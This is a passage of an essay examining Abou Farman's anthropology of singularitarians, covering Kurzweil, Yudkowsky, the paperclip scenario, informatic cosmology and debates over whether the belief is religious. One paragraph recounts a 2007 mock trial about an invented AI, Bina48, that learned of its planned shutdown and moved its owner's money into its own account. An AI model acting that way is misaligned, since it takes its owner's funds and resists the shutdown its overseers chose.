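# Abou Farman's "Re-Enchantment Cosmologies" and the anthropology of singularitarians

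## The singularitarians Farman studied, and how he studied them

The anthropologist Abou Farman published "Re-Enchantment Cosmologies: Mastery and Obsolescence in an Intelligent Universe" in *Anthropological Quarterly* in 2012 (volume 85, number 4, pages 1069–88), according to the list of his works in Cultural Anthropology's *Speculative Matter*, a companion page to one of his later articles. Farman writes about people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence and spread through the universe, and he asks what that expectation does for people without religion. The belief puts mind and purpose back into a universe that had seemed to have neither (the "re-enchantment" of the title), and it leaves humans behind (the "obsolescence").

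Singularitarians expect the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. They think people should prepare for it, hasten it or make it safe. Many also belong to transhumanism, the wider movement to overcome human physical and mental limits through technology.

Farman took his doctorate at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in 2012 and is now an associate professor at the New School for Social Research, according to his faculty page, The New School's *Abou Farman*. He is also half of the artist duo caraballo-farman. He first wrote about singularitarians in a 2010 magazine essay for general readers. His dissertation and "Re-Enchantment Cosmologies" followed in 2012, and in 2013 he published an article on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them)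 and on what counts as a person. Several more articles came before his book *On Not Dying* in 2020 and an encyclopedia entry on transhumanism in 2022. The later texts contain arguments about race and colonialism that readers should not assume are in the 2012 article.

### From Vinge's lecture to the Singularity Institute

The idea of the Singularity is older than the term. According to Critical Posthumanism, I. J. Good described in 1965 how machine intelligence might outstrip human intelligence, and Vernor Vinge popularised the term "Singularity" in 1993. Farman tells the story from Vinge onwards in *The Intelligent Universe*, his 2010 essay for Maisonneuve. His account is lively and in places partisan, and he was studying the people he describes.

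Vinge was a computer scientist, mathematician and science fiction writer. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended." He borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point past which the known laws do not hold. Likewise, once minds better than ours make the decisions, our experience is a poor guide to what they will decide.

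Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose work includes a text-to-speech device and a celebrated synthesizer, made the idea famous. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999, by the date that Faruque (2025), in *Immortality through AI?*, gives. As Farman describes it, the book already had the curves of accelerating technology and a utopia of unlimited energy, but it did not mention the Singularity. That came with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. There Kurzweil draws a single curve of technological progress from the chipping of flint tools to the microchip. The curve is exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it looks almost flat for ages and then seems to shoot upwards. In Farman's summary, we are now sitting on the elbow. (Strictly, an exponential curve has no elbow. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.)

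Singularitarians next argue that a machine more intelligent than any human would build machines more intelligent than itself, and these would build better ones in turn. Each generation would be better at designing the next, so progress would no longer depend on human engineers. They call the result an "intelligence explosion."

In his Maisonneuve essay, Farman writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI researcher proud of having no PhD, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with a programmer, Tyler Emerson. Farman names the same two founders in *Transhumanism* (2022), but this isn't independent evidence of Emerson's role. In its early days, Farman writes, the institute was essentially an email list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4." Its few subscribers were futurists from transhumanist groups and researchers pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI),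 meaning a machine with broad intellectual ability rather than skill at one task. They were very anxious about what they called the most critical event in human history, but also looked forward to it.

### Kurzweil's forecast and Yudkowsky's warning

Kurzweil wrote of a coming age of "greater beauty, greater creativity," and even of more love, and he thought existing trends would lead to it. Humans might survive by mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. On this view, people have little to decide, because those trends have held since the Stone Age and will continue.

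Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Farman describes him going to futurist symposia where Kurzweil was speaking and challenging him from the audience to say whether the Singularity would be good and how anyone might influence it. In Farman's telling, Kurzweil could not reply. Yudkowsky later complained on the SL4 list that Kurzweil was using the name "Singularity" to sell the idea that technological progress would continue as it had for a century. The result, in Yudkowsky's view, was a "pseudo-Singularity" with "luxuries" such as superintelligent servants. He thought the real one could also bring bliss, but only if people handled it properly, and that it could destroy everything they cared about. Rationalists and scientists needed to attend to it beforehand.

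Both men believed that superhuman machines were coming and that the result could be wonderful. They disagreed about whether the good result would arrive by itself or whether singularitarians had to work to bring it about.

The paperclip example explains why Yudkowsky's side did not assume the outcome would be good. In it, a superintelligence that can rearrange the atoms of any matter near it has been given one aim, to produce paperclips. It takes people apart to use their atoms, without hatred or faulty reasoning, because nothing in its aim gives it a reason to leave them alone. Unlike most stories of dangerous machines, this one involves no rebellion or malfunction, only great ability and a goal that omits human life.

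Yudkowsky called for research into "Friendly AI" as the remedy. Farman reports the consensus among singularitarians in 2010 on how it might work: if programmers give a superintelligent agent the right values at the start, it will not later want to do what we think is bad, because it will think so too. They illustrated the point with Gandhi, who would never have willingly taken a pill that would turn him into a killer. An agent judges a proposed change to its values by the values it has now, so a pacifist machine that could rewrite its own code would keep its pacifism. The argument is about why an agent would preserve its values, and it assumes that someone has already given it the right ones.

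Farman was unconvinced. Singularitarians had told him that the worst mistake was to predict a superintelligence by human standards, yet they proposed to give it human values, which he found more anthropomorphic than anything he had suggested. But the warning and the proposal are consistent, because if a machine will not have human values unless someone builds them in, that is a reason to build them in. His objection to the Gandhi example is stronger. The example treats Gandhi's pacifism as a setting in his source code, when it grew out of a life among other people and out of politics. Farman also asked who would choose the settings. The people with influence over the institute in 2010 included Kurzweil, an adviser to the US Department of Defense, and Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and libertarian investor, whom the essay calls a xenophobe.

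Kurzweil was there because the quarrel had ended in an alliance. Yudkowsky's side issued a paper on Friendly AI to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot*, and Kurzweil, whose book was about to appear, joined the institute as an adviser and then as a board member. Farman thinks the alliance gave Kurzweil a link to the activists and gave the institute his reputation and connections, including Thiel's financial support. By 2010 Kurzweil was drawing the crowds, though the agenda followed Yudkowsky's concerns.

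### The fieldwork

Farman met the singularitarians during a larger project. His dissertation, *Secular immortal* (Farman Farmaian, 2012, under his full surname), describes an ethnography, a study based on spending time among the people concerned. It covers groups in the United States that were trying to live for ever or very much longer through cryonics, biogerontology (the biology of ageing, here aimed at stopping it) and artificial intelligence. Farman calls the whole pursuit immortalism and defines it as an active commitment to transcend, through technology, the limits that end a person's biological life. The catalogue record lists Talal Asad, an anthropologist well known for his work on secularism, as "Contributor," presumably because he supervised the dissertation.

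This setting shaped what Farman looked for. He came to the Singularity by studying how people who don't believe in an afterlife deal with death. A researcher from computer science or the study of technological risk would probably have spent more time on whether Yudkowsky was right.

The dissertation's abstract names the kinds of group and the country but gives no dates, sites or number of interviews. Other texts supply some of these details. Farman (2019), in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, describes a mock trial he attended on 10 December 2007. Terasem, a transhumanist group based on the Florida coast near Cape Canaveral, hosted it. In the invented case, an AI named Bina48 had learned that its owner meant to shut it down and had moved his ten million dollars of gaming winnings into its own account. A real judge had to decide whether Bina48 was competent to stand trial or whether this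 was like "suing a toaster oven." The experts who testified included Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Max More, a philosopher who later ran the cryonics company Alcor. The audience cheered when the judge declared Bina48 a legal person. Farman also visited Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research centre in California, and interviewed Daniel Kraft, who directed its medical programme, but he does not date the visit.

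The Maisonneuve essay gives the closest view of the singularitarians. It describes the fourth Singularity Summit, which drew more than nine hundred people to New York in the autumn of 2009. The speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers and the mathematician and physicist Stephen Wolfram. In the audience were neuroscientists, programmers, researchers from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and graduate students, some in T-shirts that read "Homo Sapiens Siliconis." In the hallway, Ben Goertzel, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, talked to Farman about the day when other minds would surpass humans. When Farman described scenarios in which humans and machines formed destructive alliances, Michael Vassar, the institute's president, dismissed them all as anthropomorphism.

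Outside the building Farman found Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who had trained as a theoretical physicist. Prisco had flown in from Italy as "a political statement" of support. Before he left, he had written a blog post titled "I am a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity," which started a furious argument online. The charge of political innocence angered Prisco. He had grown up with Marxism, he said, and knew perfectly well that technology is political. He would disagree civilly with people who told him that the Singularity was impossible or undesirable, but he would not put up with being called a naive science fiction fan.

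The NYC Future Salon had arranged a rival session seventy blocks downtown, in the back room of a bar on 23rd Street, with just the sort of critic Prisco had in mind. Jamais Cascio was a research fellow at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, and had spoken at the Summit in 2007. He took modafinil, a drug that people use to stay alert, and expected intelligent machines before long, so he was not opposed to technology. But he objected to what he called the "Singularity mythology," in which a greater mind appears and we become part of it. Cascio expected no such rupture, because humans write the code and would go on shaping what intelligent systems did. He told the room that "software is political" and that AGI would have politics too.

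He also said that many of the Singularity's proponents dislike being human, the body and the mess of human relations. This is one observer's impression of people he had fallen out with, and Farman offers nothing to test it against. Prisco and Cascio are closer on politics than they are made to appear. Both hold that technology is political, but they disagree about whether singularitarians have noticed. Farman leans towards Cascio, pointing out that Kurzweil, in his book, praises the Department of Defense for its gadgets without discussing what they are for.

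### What such fieldwork can show

Conversations and conference visits are good evidence of what prominent singularitarians say, how they defend it and which objections bother them. Vassar's impatience and Prisco's temper would not show up in a questionnaire. But Farman's sources are leaders, speakers and people keen enough to travel overseas for a conference, and the essay doesn't show how many others agreed with them. Nine hundred people went to the Summit, and the World Transhumanist Association claimed six thousand members, but attending or joining doesn't prove that someone believes in the Singularity, as Prisco's blog post shows.

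In 2019 Farman described himself as generally critical of transhumanist ideas, and his magazine essay is openly sarcastic about some of the people in it. Maisonneuve's *Intelligent Reactions to 'The Intelligent Universe'* includes a comment from the futurist blog Sentient Developments, which called the essay a must-read by someone who had "clearly done his homework," but also complained of his sleight of hand in dismissing things. The comment is a good reason to trust Farman's reporting of what singularitarians think, but also a reason for more care with his verdicts on them.

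Reviewers found little from the hallway and the bar in the 2020 book. In *Review of On Not Dying*, the anthropologist Jean Langford judged it less an ethnography of cryonics than an analysis of secular views of death, with the immortalists largely representing intellectual positions. This was only partly a complaint, since the lack of rounded characters left room for history and philosophy (and for some theoretical disagreements of her own). *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's review in Public Books, credits Farman with being among the first in the discipline to take transhumanists seriously. It also contrasts his theory-building with Anya Bernstein's book on Russian transhumanists, which focuses more on characters and scenes. The book they reviewed came out eight years after the article. The 2010 essay has many characters and scenes, but it gives each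 only a few paragraphs, and Goertzel, Vassar, Prisco and Cascio appear there chiefly to argue a position.

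## How an intelligent universe gives humans a purpose and makes them obsolete

The people at the Singularity Summit argued mostly about machines, but the 2012 article is about the universe in which they expected those machines to appear. Genovese takes two claims from it in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, a 2026 book chapter on the pursuit of immortality and life in space. First, these technologists believe the universe is fundamentally made of information, which naturally organises itself into intelligence, so biology is only the platform intelligence currently uses. Second, people who hope for immortality and a future in space see the universe as an "enchanted place," intentional and profound instead of cold and meaningless. Genovese applies the first claim to the billionaires Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, whereas Farman's evidence comes mostly from futurists and researchers.

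Farman's other writings supply the steps between the two claims, though the later ones may go further than he did in 2012.

### Weber's disenchantment and Kurzweil's six epochs

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote that the fate of modern times was "the disenchantment of the world." According to a summary on the website Integral World, he meant that people had stopped believing in "mysterious incalculable forces" in nature and now believed that they could in principle know anything and master the world by "technical means and calculations." The thesis is about what people think they could find out, which may be far more than they know. Someone who doesn't know why a bridge stays up still lives in a disenchanted world if she assumes that an engineer could explain it and that nobody needs to appease a spirit in the river.

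People gained power over nature in this way but lost any purpose they might have found in it. Singularitarians want to keep the power and get the purpose back. They expect calculation itself, in the form of computers, to put mind back into nature, whereas a Romantic poet might turn against calculation.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contains the whole argument in one story. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, lists the six epochs into which Kurzweil divides the history of the universe. Farman, in a later essay for The Immanent Frame, explains what form information takes in each:

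1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: information in DNA.
3. Brains: information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: information in designs.
5. The Singularity: technology merges with human intelligence.
6. The universe "wakes up": intelligence spreads outwards until it saturates all matter.

Wiley adds that Kurzweil expects the final expansion to approach the speed of light, or to exceed it if there is a way around that limit.

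### The question scientists stopped asking

Most scientists would accept the first four epochs as plain history. Atoms came before cells, cells before brains, and brains before computers. But most scientists would not assign this history a purpose.

In the Maisonneuve essay, Farman quotes the naturalist John Tyndall, who told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1874 that he and his colleagues would take from theology "the entire domain of cosmological theory." Farman writes that no scientist today would make such a claim, because scientists long ago gave up trying to reveal a greater purpose to our existence.

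This is only partly right. Tyndall's side won much of what he asked for, since people now look to physicists rather than clergy for the age of the universe. But scientists did not take over the question of purpose. In The Immanent Frame, Farman himself distinguishes the astronomer's cosmology, which describes what is out there and how it came to be, from the anthropologist's, which includes our relationship to it. He also writes there that the retreat from questions of meaning dates to Immanuel Kant at the latest, most of a century before Tyndall's speech. Tyndall is therefore good evidence of how ambitious a Victorian scientist could sound, but not that scientists once had a purpose to offer.

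Religious authorities had meanwhile lost their hold on the question too. CASTAC's *After, and Before, Anthropos*, an anthropology blog post, credits Farman with arguing convincingly that this loss of monopoly was one of the conditions that allowed transhumanism to become a self-conscious movement. If the Church can no longer speak with authority about eternity, perhaps futurists can, and Kurzweil tries to. He begins his book by reflecting on "our place in the universe," and six hundred pages later he concludes that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge."

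### Finite lives

In his dissertation, Farman Farmaian describes immortalists as trying to counter a sense that human life is "finite, incomplete and purposeless," which helps explain the appeal of such an answer. He means the life of the species as well as of each person, and this makes the problem harder. People who expect no afterlife can still tell themselves that their children or their work will carry on. But if the species will also disappear, in the heat death of the universe or some earlier disaster, this only postpones the problem.

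Farman takes this further in a 2017 essay for the CASTAC blog, *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere*. He argues that secular humanists had made death bearable by treating it as what gives a life its meaning, as in a tragedy. He calls this a fairy tale, no better than the one about eternal life. In any case, it requires survivors who can look back and find the meaning, and there would be no survivors after extinction.

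The 2010 essay also offers a more political reason. People had expected progress but got Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Guantánamo. Farman thinks that many had lost faith in the state and in social reform, and that singularitarians offered them the hope that rearranging the world's atoms might improve it even if rearranging society didn't.

The weakest step in Farman's argument is the one from annihilation to absurdity. In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, her comment on the 2020 book, Langford asks why one must lead to the other, and what prevents secular people from simply rejoicing that they can take part, however briefly, in a limitless and random cosmos. Many secular people seem to manage this, or never think about heat death. Farman did his fieldwork among people who were trying not to die, who are a poor sample for judging how much the average atheist worries about it. His account can explain why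 Kurzweil's story appeals to those who feel the lack of a purpose, but it doesn't show that everyone without religion feels that lack.

### Matter, life and mind as information

Kurzweil describes atoms, bacteria, brains and computers all as information. This gives the order in which they appeared a theme that would not otherwise be obvious.

Information theory began in engineering. Its founder, Claude Shannon, measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a draw among eight equally likely options carries three. Farman writes in The Immanent Frame that within a decade people were applying the theory to biology, psychology, robotics and physics. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler eventually declared that "all things physical are information-theoretic in origin."

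Farman calls the resulting picture an informatic cosmology, in which everything is information and the universe tends towards greater intelligence. In his 2022 encyclopedia entry, he sets out its reasoning in three parts. First, all matter consists of patterns of information, or can at least be encoded as such, so humans, other animals and non-living things lie on a continuum. Second, humans are one instance of a development from simple patterns to complex ones, and superintelligence will come after them. Third, since a computer can move information from one medium to another, it could also move a mind out of the brain.

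Respectable scientists believe much of this. Farman cites Seth Lloyd, an MIT engineer who works on quantum computers and describes the history of the universe as one huge quantum computation, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote of a universe that grows without limit "in richness and complexity." Singularitarians are therefore not alone in holding the information view, but they go further than most in drawing from it a conclusion about what humans are for.

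But Shannon's definition cannot support that conclusion. By his measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of Darwin, because the next letter is harder to guess. More information in this sense doesn't mean more intelligence, or even more order. Kurzweil needs a richer definition, and one appears in Farman's description of the sixth epoch, where the intelligence that fills the universe is "purpose-driven information." Purpose is included in the definition of the last epoch, and nobody has derived it from the physics of the first.

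### From a trend to a purpose

The epochs appear to have a direction when information is treated as their common theme. Each contains more complex patterns than the one before, and the pace quickens. Farman finds this direction the most striking feature of informatic cosmologies. Nineteenth-century physicists had predicted that entropy, roughly the disorder of a closed system, would rise until nothing more could happen. In Kurzweil's universe, order increases instead. Farman calls this the "great trick" of information because it calms the fear of such an end.

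However, living things and computers build up order only locally, by giving off heat that increases the entropy around them. Four billion years of evolution therefore break no law of physics, but this gives no assurance about the very distant future.

Singularitarians like Kurzweil treat the trend as a telos, an end towards which the universe is developing, and they judge that end to be good. This adds a purpose to the trend, since a direction alone doesn't imply one. Farman's 2022 entry compares them with the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher whose sketch of human progress, which Farman dates to 1792, also had a telos without a god. Condorcet divided history into ten epochs leading to a better human society. Humans would still be living in the last epoch, when the growth of knowledge would end inequality.

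### Mastery and obsolescence

In Kurzweil's story humans matter most in the fourth and fifth epochs, when they invent technology and use it to bring about the Singularity. No other species could have done this, so humans have a part in the history of the universe that astronomy would not have revealed. This is the "mastery" in Farman's subtitle. In the sixth epoch their civilisation expands and turns the "dumb matter" it meets into "sublimely intelligent—transcendent—matter and energy." In the version quoted as the epigraph to *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, the passage goes on to predict that the Singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit," which is an explicit statement of re-enchantment.

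By then, though, the universe no longer needs humans. In his 2017 essay for CASTAC, Farman writes that at the height of its achievement "the human produces its own obsolescence – or, more likely, extinction," and that for transhumanists this is what humans are for. Farman thinks transhumanists are unusual because they regard being surpassed as success. Critics often accuse them of hubris, but he thinks this misses the point, because a tragic hero destroyed by his own ambition doesn't intend his downfall.

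The best evidence is what Ben Goertzel told Farman at the 2009 Summit, as reported in Maisonneuve. "Are ants obsolete or pigs obsolete?" Goertzel asked. They go on doing what they do, he said, but they are not the most complex or interesting creatures on the planet, and he assumed that humans would end up in the same position. He hoped that some would continue in their current form. So obsolescence, for Goertzel, does not require extinction. (The pigs may not be as reassuring as he intended, considering why there are so many of them.)

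Goertzel then went further, saying that "if it really came down to it," he would not hesitate to "annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing." Farman introduces this remark by saying that Goertzel is "not opposed to annihilation," which is too broad, because Goertzel spoke only of giving up his own life. But the remark shows how highly he valued the superbeing. He had also written in *Forbes* that there was "intrinsic value in helping higher intelligence come into existence," just as there was in helping other humans, because the future minds would experience growth and joy beyond human capability.

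Kurzweil is less clear about obsolescence. He writes of "our human-machine civilization" and expects people to merge with their machines and travel outwards with them. Humans survive this only if someone who has become software and spread across a galaxy is still human. Farman suspects that singularitarians generally thought humans would be obsolete and that many had learned not to say so openly.

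The combination of human purpose and obsolescence predates powerful computers. Farman's 2022 entry discusses "Transhumanism," a 1957 essay by Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and eugenicist who was the first director of UNESCO. Huxley begins by saying that after a thousand million years of evolution, "the universe is becoming conscious of itself" in a few human beings. Their destiny, he writes, is to act as "an agent for the rest of the world" and realise its potential as fully as possible. Farman observes that this puts humans in charge of evolution but also makes them mere vehicles for something larger than themselves.

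Huxley did not take the second idea very far. He wanted "techniques of spiritual development," did not mention machines in the essay, and imagined humanity as a whole transcending itself, with no successor replacing it. Farman argues that later transhumanists took Huxley's logic to its end by having humanity give way to computers. They could have stopped where he did, because the idea of a universe becoming conscious does not require humans to be only a temporary part of it. That conclusion needs a further premise, that other minds will be better at whatever humans are for. If that purpose is intelligence, and machines become more intelligent than humans, then the premise holds and humans lose their importance, because it depended on their intelligence.

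Humans can have a purpose in an intelligent universe and still become obsolete, just as parents can matter enormously to a child who will outlive and outdo them. But this prospect appeals only to people who care more about intelligence than about their own species. Farman opens his 2010 essay by asking readers to look at the universe from the point of view of Intelligence itself, and from that point of view the story ends happily.

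### Where Yudkowsky does not fit

Farman's argument describes Kurzweil and Goertzel well, since both regard the growth of intelligence as good in itself, but it is a poor description of Yudkowsky. He imagines a paperclip-making superintelligence that is far more intelligent than any human and produces a future with nothing of value in it.

If this machine appeared in Kurzweil's fifth epoch, it would spread from Earth at nearly the speed of light and reorganise all the dumb matter in its way. Kurzweil might object that the universe would not have woken up, because paperclips are not intelligent matter, but the same problem arises with a machine built only to calculate digits of pi. It would turn the stars into computers and fill the universe with intelligence that served a goal nobody cares about. If that would be a disaster, intelligence cannot be the purpose of the universe or of human life,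 because it is a means whose value depends on what it is used for.

Farman noticed the difference between the two men, and in the Maisonneuve essay he attributes Yudkowsky's fears to "the humanist in him." A humanist who wants superintelligence to serve human values does not believe that humans exist to make way for it. Yet Goertzel was a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky had helped found, so one small organisation included people with incompatible views of what intelligence is worth.

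Farman could reasonably reply that Yudkowsky rejects Kurzweil's optimism but keeps the structure of his story. In Yudkowsky's version, the most critical event in human history is still approaching, and the future of everything within reach still depends on it. A few people alive now must handle it properly, and if they succeed, they will have created minds that make human intelligence obsolete. In one respect Yudkowsky gives humans an even larger part than Kurzweil does, because he doesn't think the good outcome will come by itself. People who had thought of themselves as a passing accident in an empty universe would find plenty of purpose in that role.

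The reply explains why such different people could belong to one movement, but it means that the purpose belongs to the people who do the work and the universe has none. Yudkowsky's universe is as disenchanted as Weber's. Its matter will become paperclips or anything else depending on how somebody writes a program, and the universe has no tendency of its own towards the good. So Farman can still claim that the Singularity gives secular people a role on a cosmic scale, but the stronger claim that Genovese takes from the 2012 article, that these people perceive the universe itself as intentional, does not apply to Yudkowsky.

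### Is a mind only information?

Philosophers and literary scholars have also attacked the belief by denying that a mind is information. Farman reports two of their objections in his 2022 entry. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil, wrote that "increased computational power" is a different order of thing from "consciousness in computers." A machine might outperform people at every task and still have no experiences. If Searle is right, the sixth epoch could go exactly as Kurzweil predicts without the universe waking up, because all that computation could happen without consciousness. Goertzel's case would suffer more, since it depends on future minds feeling growth and joy.

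Katherine Hayles, a scholar of literature and technology, objects to mind uploading. She argues that people who think a mind can leave the brain and run on a computer have brought back Descartes's division between mind and matter, although they call themselves materialists. In her view, a state of silicon cannot be the same as a state of neurons and synapses. Singularitarians can answer that a pattern needs some matter but not any particular matter, as a tune needs an instrument but not necessarily a piano. The two sides disagree about whether a mind is like a tune in this respect.

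The philosopher David Roden points out that Hayles's objection leaves room for new kinds of powerful mental states in machines, even if these are nothing like ours. This makes the outlook worse for humans, because if Hayles is right about uploading and Roden about machines, superior minds could arise but humans could not join them by uploading their minds.

Neither objection damages Farman's account, because he describes what singularitarians believe without endorsing it. To show that he was wrong, a critic would need evidence about the singularitarians themselves, and Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario is evidence of that kind.

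Farman agrees with Searle on the main point. In *Response to Langford's review of On Not Dying*, he writes that information processing is not the same as consciousness. A logic gate can make a mistake, but he doubts that it can have a sense of sin or failure. Yet he does not want to return to a universe of dead matter with a few minds locked inside skulls. Drawing on his work with Shipibo-Conibo healers in Peru, he suggests that mind radiates throughout the universe at various intensities and that many kinds of being take part in it. This is also a re-enchanted cosmology, but without computers. He published it well after 2012 and may not have held this view when he wrote the article. Still, it helps explain why he later often criticizes singularitarians for having too narrow an idea of mind, but seldom calls them foolish for looking for mind in the universe.

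## Whether singularitarian belief is religion, secular thought or a mixture

People often mock the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds," as Farman notes in his essay for The Immanent Frame, a website of the Social Science Research Council. Some Protestants believe that in the rapture, Christ will take the living faithful up to heaven. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) reports that many transhumanists mock fellow transhumanists in the same way, dismissing singularitarianism as religious belief in a "TechnoRapture." Some scholars of religion make the comparison seriously, and Farman thinks they are mistaken.

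### The machine future as an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the fullest case for a religious reading. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci describes early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers as feeling alienated in this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and expecting to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he finds the same pattern in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about mind uploading before Kurzweil did. In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, good people suffer, but God will soon defeat evil and give them glorified bodies in an everlasting kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil blame suffering on brains that are slow, forgetful and mortal, and they expect evolution to overcome these limits soon, so that uploaded minds live for ever as software. Even the dead may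 return, since both men think a person is a pattern that a powerful enough computer could reproduce.

The parallel extends to the order of events. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out that in Christian tradition Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world is destroyed. Moravec and Kurzweil likewise expect technology to produce a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

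Geraci accepts that almost none of these authors believe in God, but he uses a definition of religion that doesn't require a god. He takes it from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to what is above and below the human. Geraci also borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake," for a fraudulent set of practices that still gives people transcendence, meaning and a community, as a religion does. He doesn't accuse Kurzweil of hiding anything; Kurzweil himself wrote of a "spiritual quest" and of the need for a new religion.

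Geraci uses Japan to show that a different religious background produces different expectations of machines. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he said no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. Geraci argues that Western writers who had absorbed the apocalyptic tradition imagined machines as a way out of the body. But Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, and he admits that the Japanese research needs far more data.

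Geraci's parallel with Christian apocalypse also has gaps. The God of Revelation judges people and condemns some of them, whereas Kurzweil doesn't require people to be good to be uploaded. Apocalyptic believers are certain that God will win, but Yudkowsky thinks the future could go to an AI that fills it with paperclips. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. In a 2022 encyclopedia entry, Farman similarly argues against Geraci that treating the machine future as an extension of Christian apocalypse doesn't account for the new technologies, philosophies and kinds of person that transhumanism produces.

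The religious reading has still persisted. In the Canadian dissertation *Transhumanism: A Religion without Religion*, Sherbert (2024) calls transhumanism "a survival of Christian religious ideology" in a "secular-scientific guise."

### Kurzweil and the Jesuit

The theologian Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, only partly recognises transhumanism as a disguised Christianity. He calls Kurzweil's view of humanity the "midwife" proposal, because in it humans bring superior minds into being and then have no further role. He finds a second version in James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that the Earth regulates itself like an organism. Lovelock expected electronic beings to replace humans gradually, and perhaps to keep some as pets.

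Christian thinkers had already written something similar. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, called humankind "evolution becoming conscious of itself," and the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner thought matter was disposed to evolve towards spirit. (Teilhard credited his phrase to Julian Huxley, so here a priest was borrowing from an atheist.)

Dorobantu nevertheless thinks the likeness is superficial. The Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae held that humans can make the world spiritual only with God's help, and that they do it so that God and humans can meet there in love. In Kurzweil's account, the universe fills with intelligence for no further purpose, and Dorobantu asks what it would do next. He also argues that Christians do not need a successor species. In their view, the universe woke up when it produced a creature able to have a relationship with God,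 and God then became one of those creatures.

So the obsolescence in Farman's subtitle has no counterpart in this theology. A Christian may hope for a transformed body, but not to be replaced by a better kind of being. This counts against calling Kurzweil's story Christianity in new words. It does less to weaken Geraci's claim about where the story came from, which Dorobantu accepts, since people can inherit an idea and change it substantially.

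Dorobantu is defending his own faith when he judges its account more satisfying, but he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on it. If the universe favours intelligence, astronomers should see signs of older civilisations spreading through it, and they see none. Kurzweil replies that humans must be the first. He admits that this is wildly improbable but says that somebody has to be first. Dorobantu concludes that the midwife proposal is no more scientific than theology, and that theologians are more open about it.

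### An eschatology without God

Farman uses "secular" to mean more than science, so he would not be troubled to hear that Kurzweil's purpose for the universe isn't science. In *Towards a Post-Secular Aesthetics*, Farman (2013) calls the secular a "background code" that limits what people do and assume, whatever they privately believe. A devout woman in New York follows this code when a doctor certifies her husband's death and a court divides his property, even if she is sure that he is in heaven. Neither the doctor nor the court will take her belief into account. In his 2020 book, which Langford quotes, Farman insists that secularism has "its own tradition and logic" and is not a repressed form of religion.

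Part of that tradition is what Langford, describing the book, calls a "secular eschatology." An eschatology is an account of last things, and a secular one has no judgment or heaven. Doctors and lawyers decide when a person has died, biologists explain that species become extinct, and physicists work out how the universe might end. Bialecki's review in Public Books explains that people might find this hard to live with because medicine gives them a few dwindling decades, while science describes billions of years in which they will have no part. Immortalists try to live into that future with the help of cryonics and computers. Farman therefore treats their hopes as a response to a problem that secular thought created, and he can explain them without appealing to a hidden Christianity.

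The predicted heat death of the universe is good evidence for Farman's view that secular thought can produce its own eschatology, because physicists arrived at it without drawing on the Book of Revelation. It is harder to say whether secular thought can produce a hopeful eschatology. An ending in which the dead return and nobody dies again looks more like an idea people already knew from religion.

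Farman attributes the resemblance to secular thought's retreat from the question of cosmic purpose, which he traces back to Kant. He writes in the SSRC essay that because science and secular knowledge "abdicated" the question, any answer to it "is quickly off-loaded to religion." He sees nothing "intrinsically religious" about a theory of how we are related to the cosmos. Bialecki compares the result to adverse possession, the legal rule by which someone who occupies land for long enough comes to own it. In this comparison, transhumanists have taken up a question that religion once answered and secular thinkers abandoned.

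Farman is right that a religious question can have a secular answer. Priests once explained epidemics, and nobody thinks epidemiology is a religion because it answers the same question. But epidemiologists replaced the priests' answer with one they could test. Kurzweil has no test for his answer about the purpose of the universe, so the comparison doesn't show that his answer is secular.

The philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg had a similar argument in the twentieth century about the idea of progress. Löwith thought modern people had taken it from the Christian hope of salvation. Blumenberg thought they had developed it independently and then stretched it to answer questions theology had left behind. Geraci is closer to Löwith, and Farman is closer to Blumenberg.

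### What transhumanists believe about God

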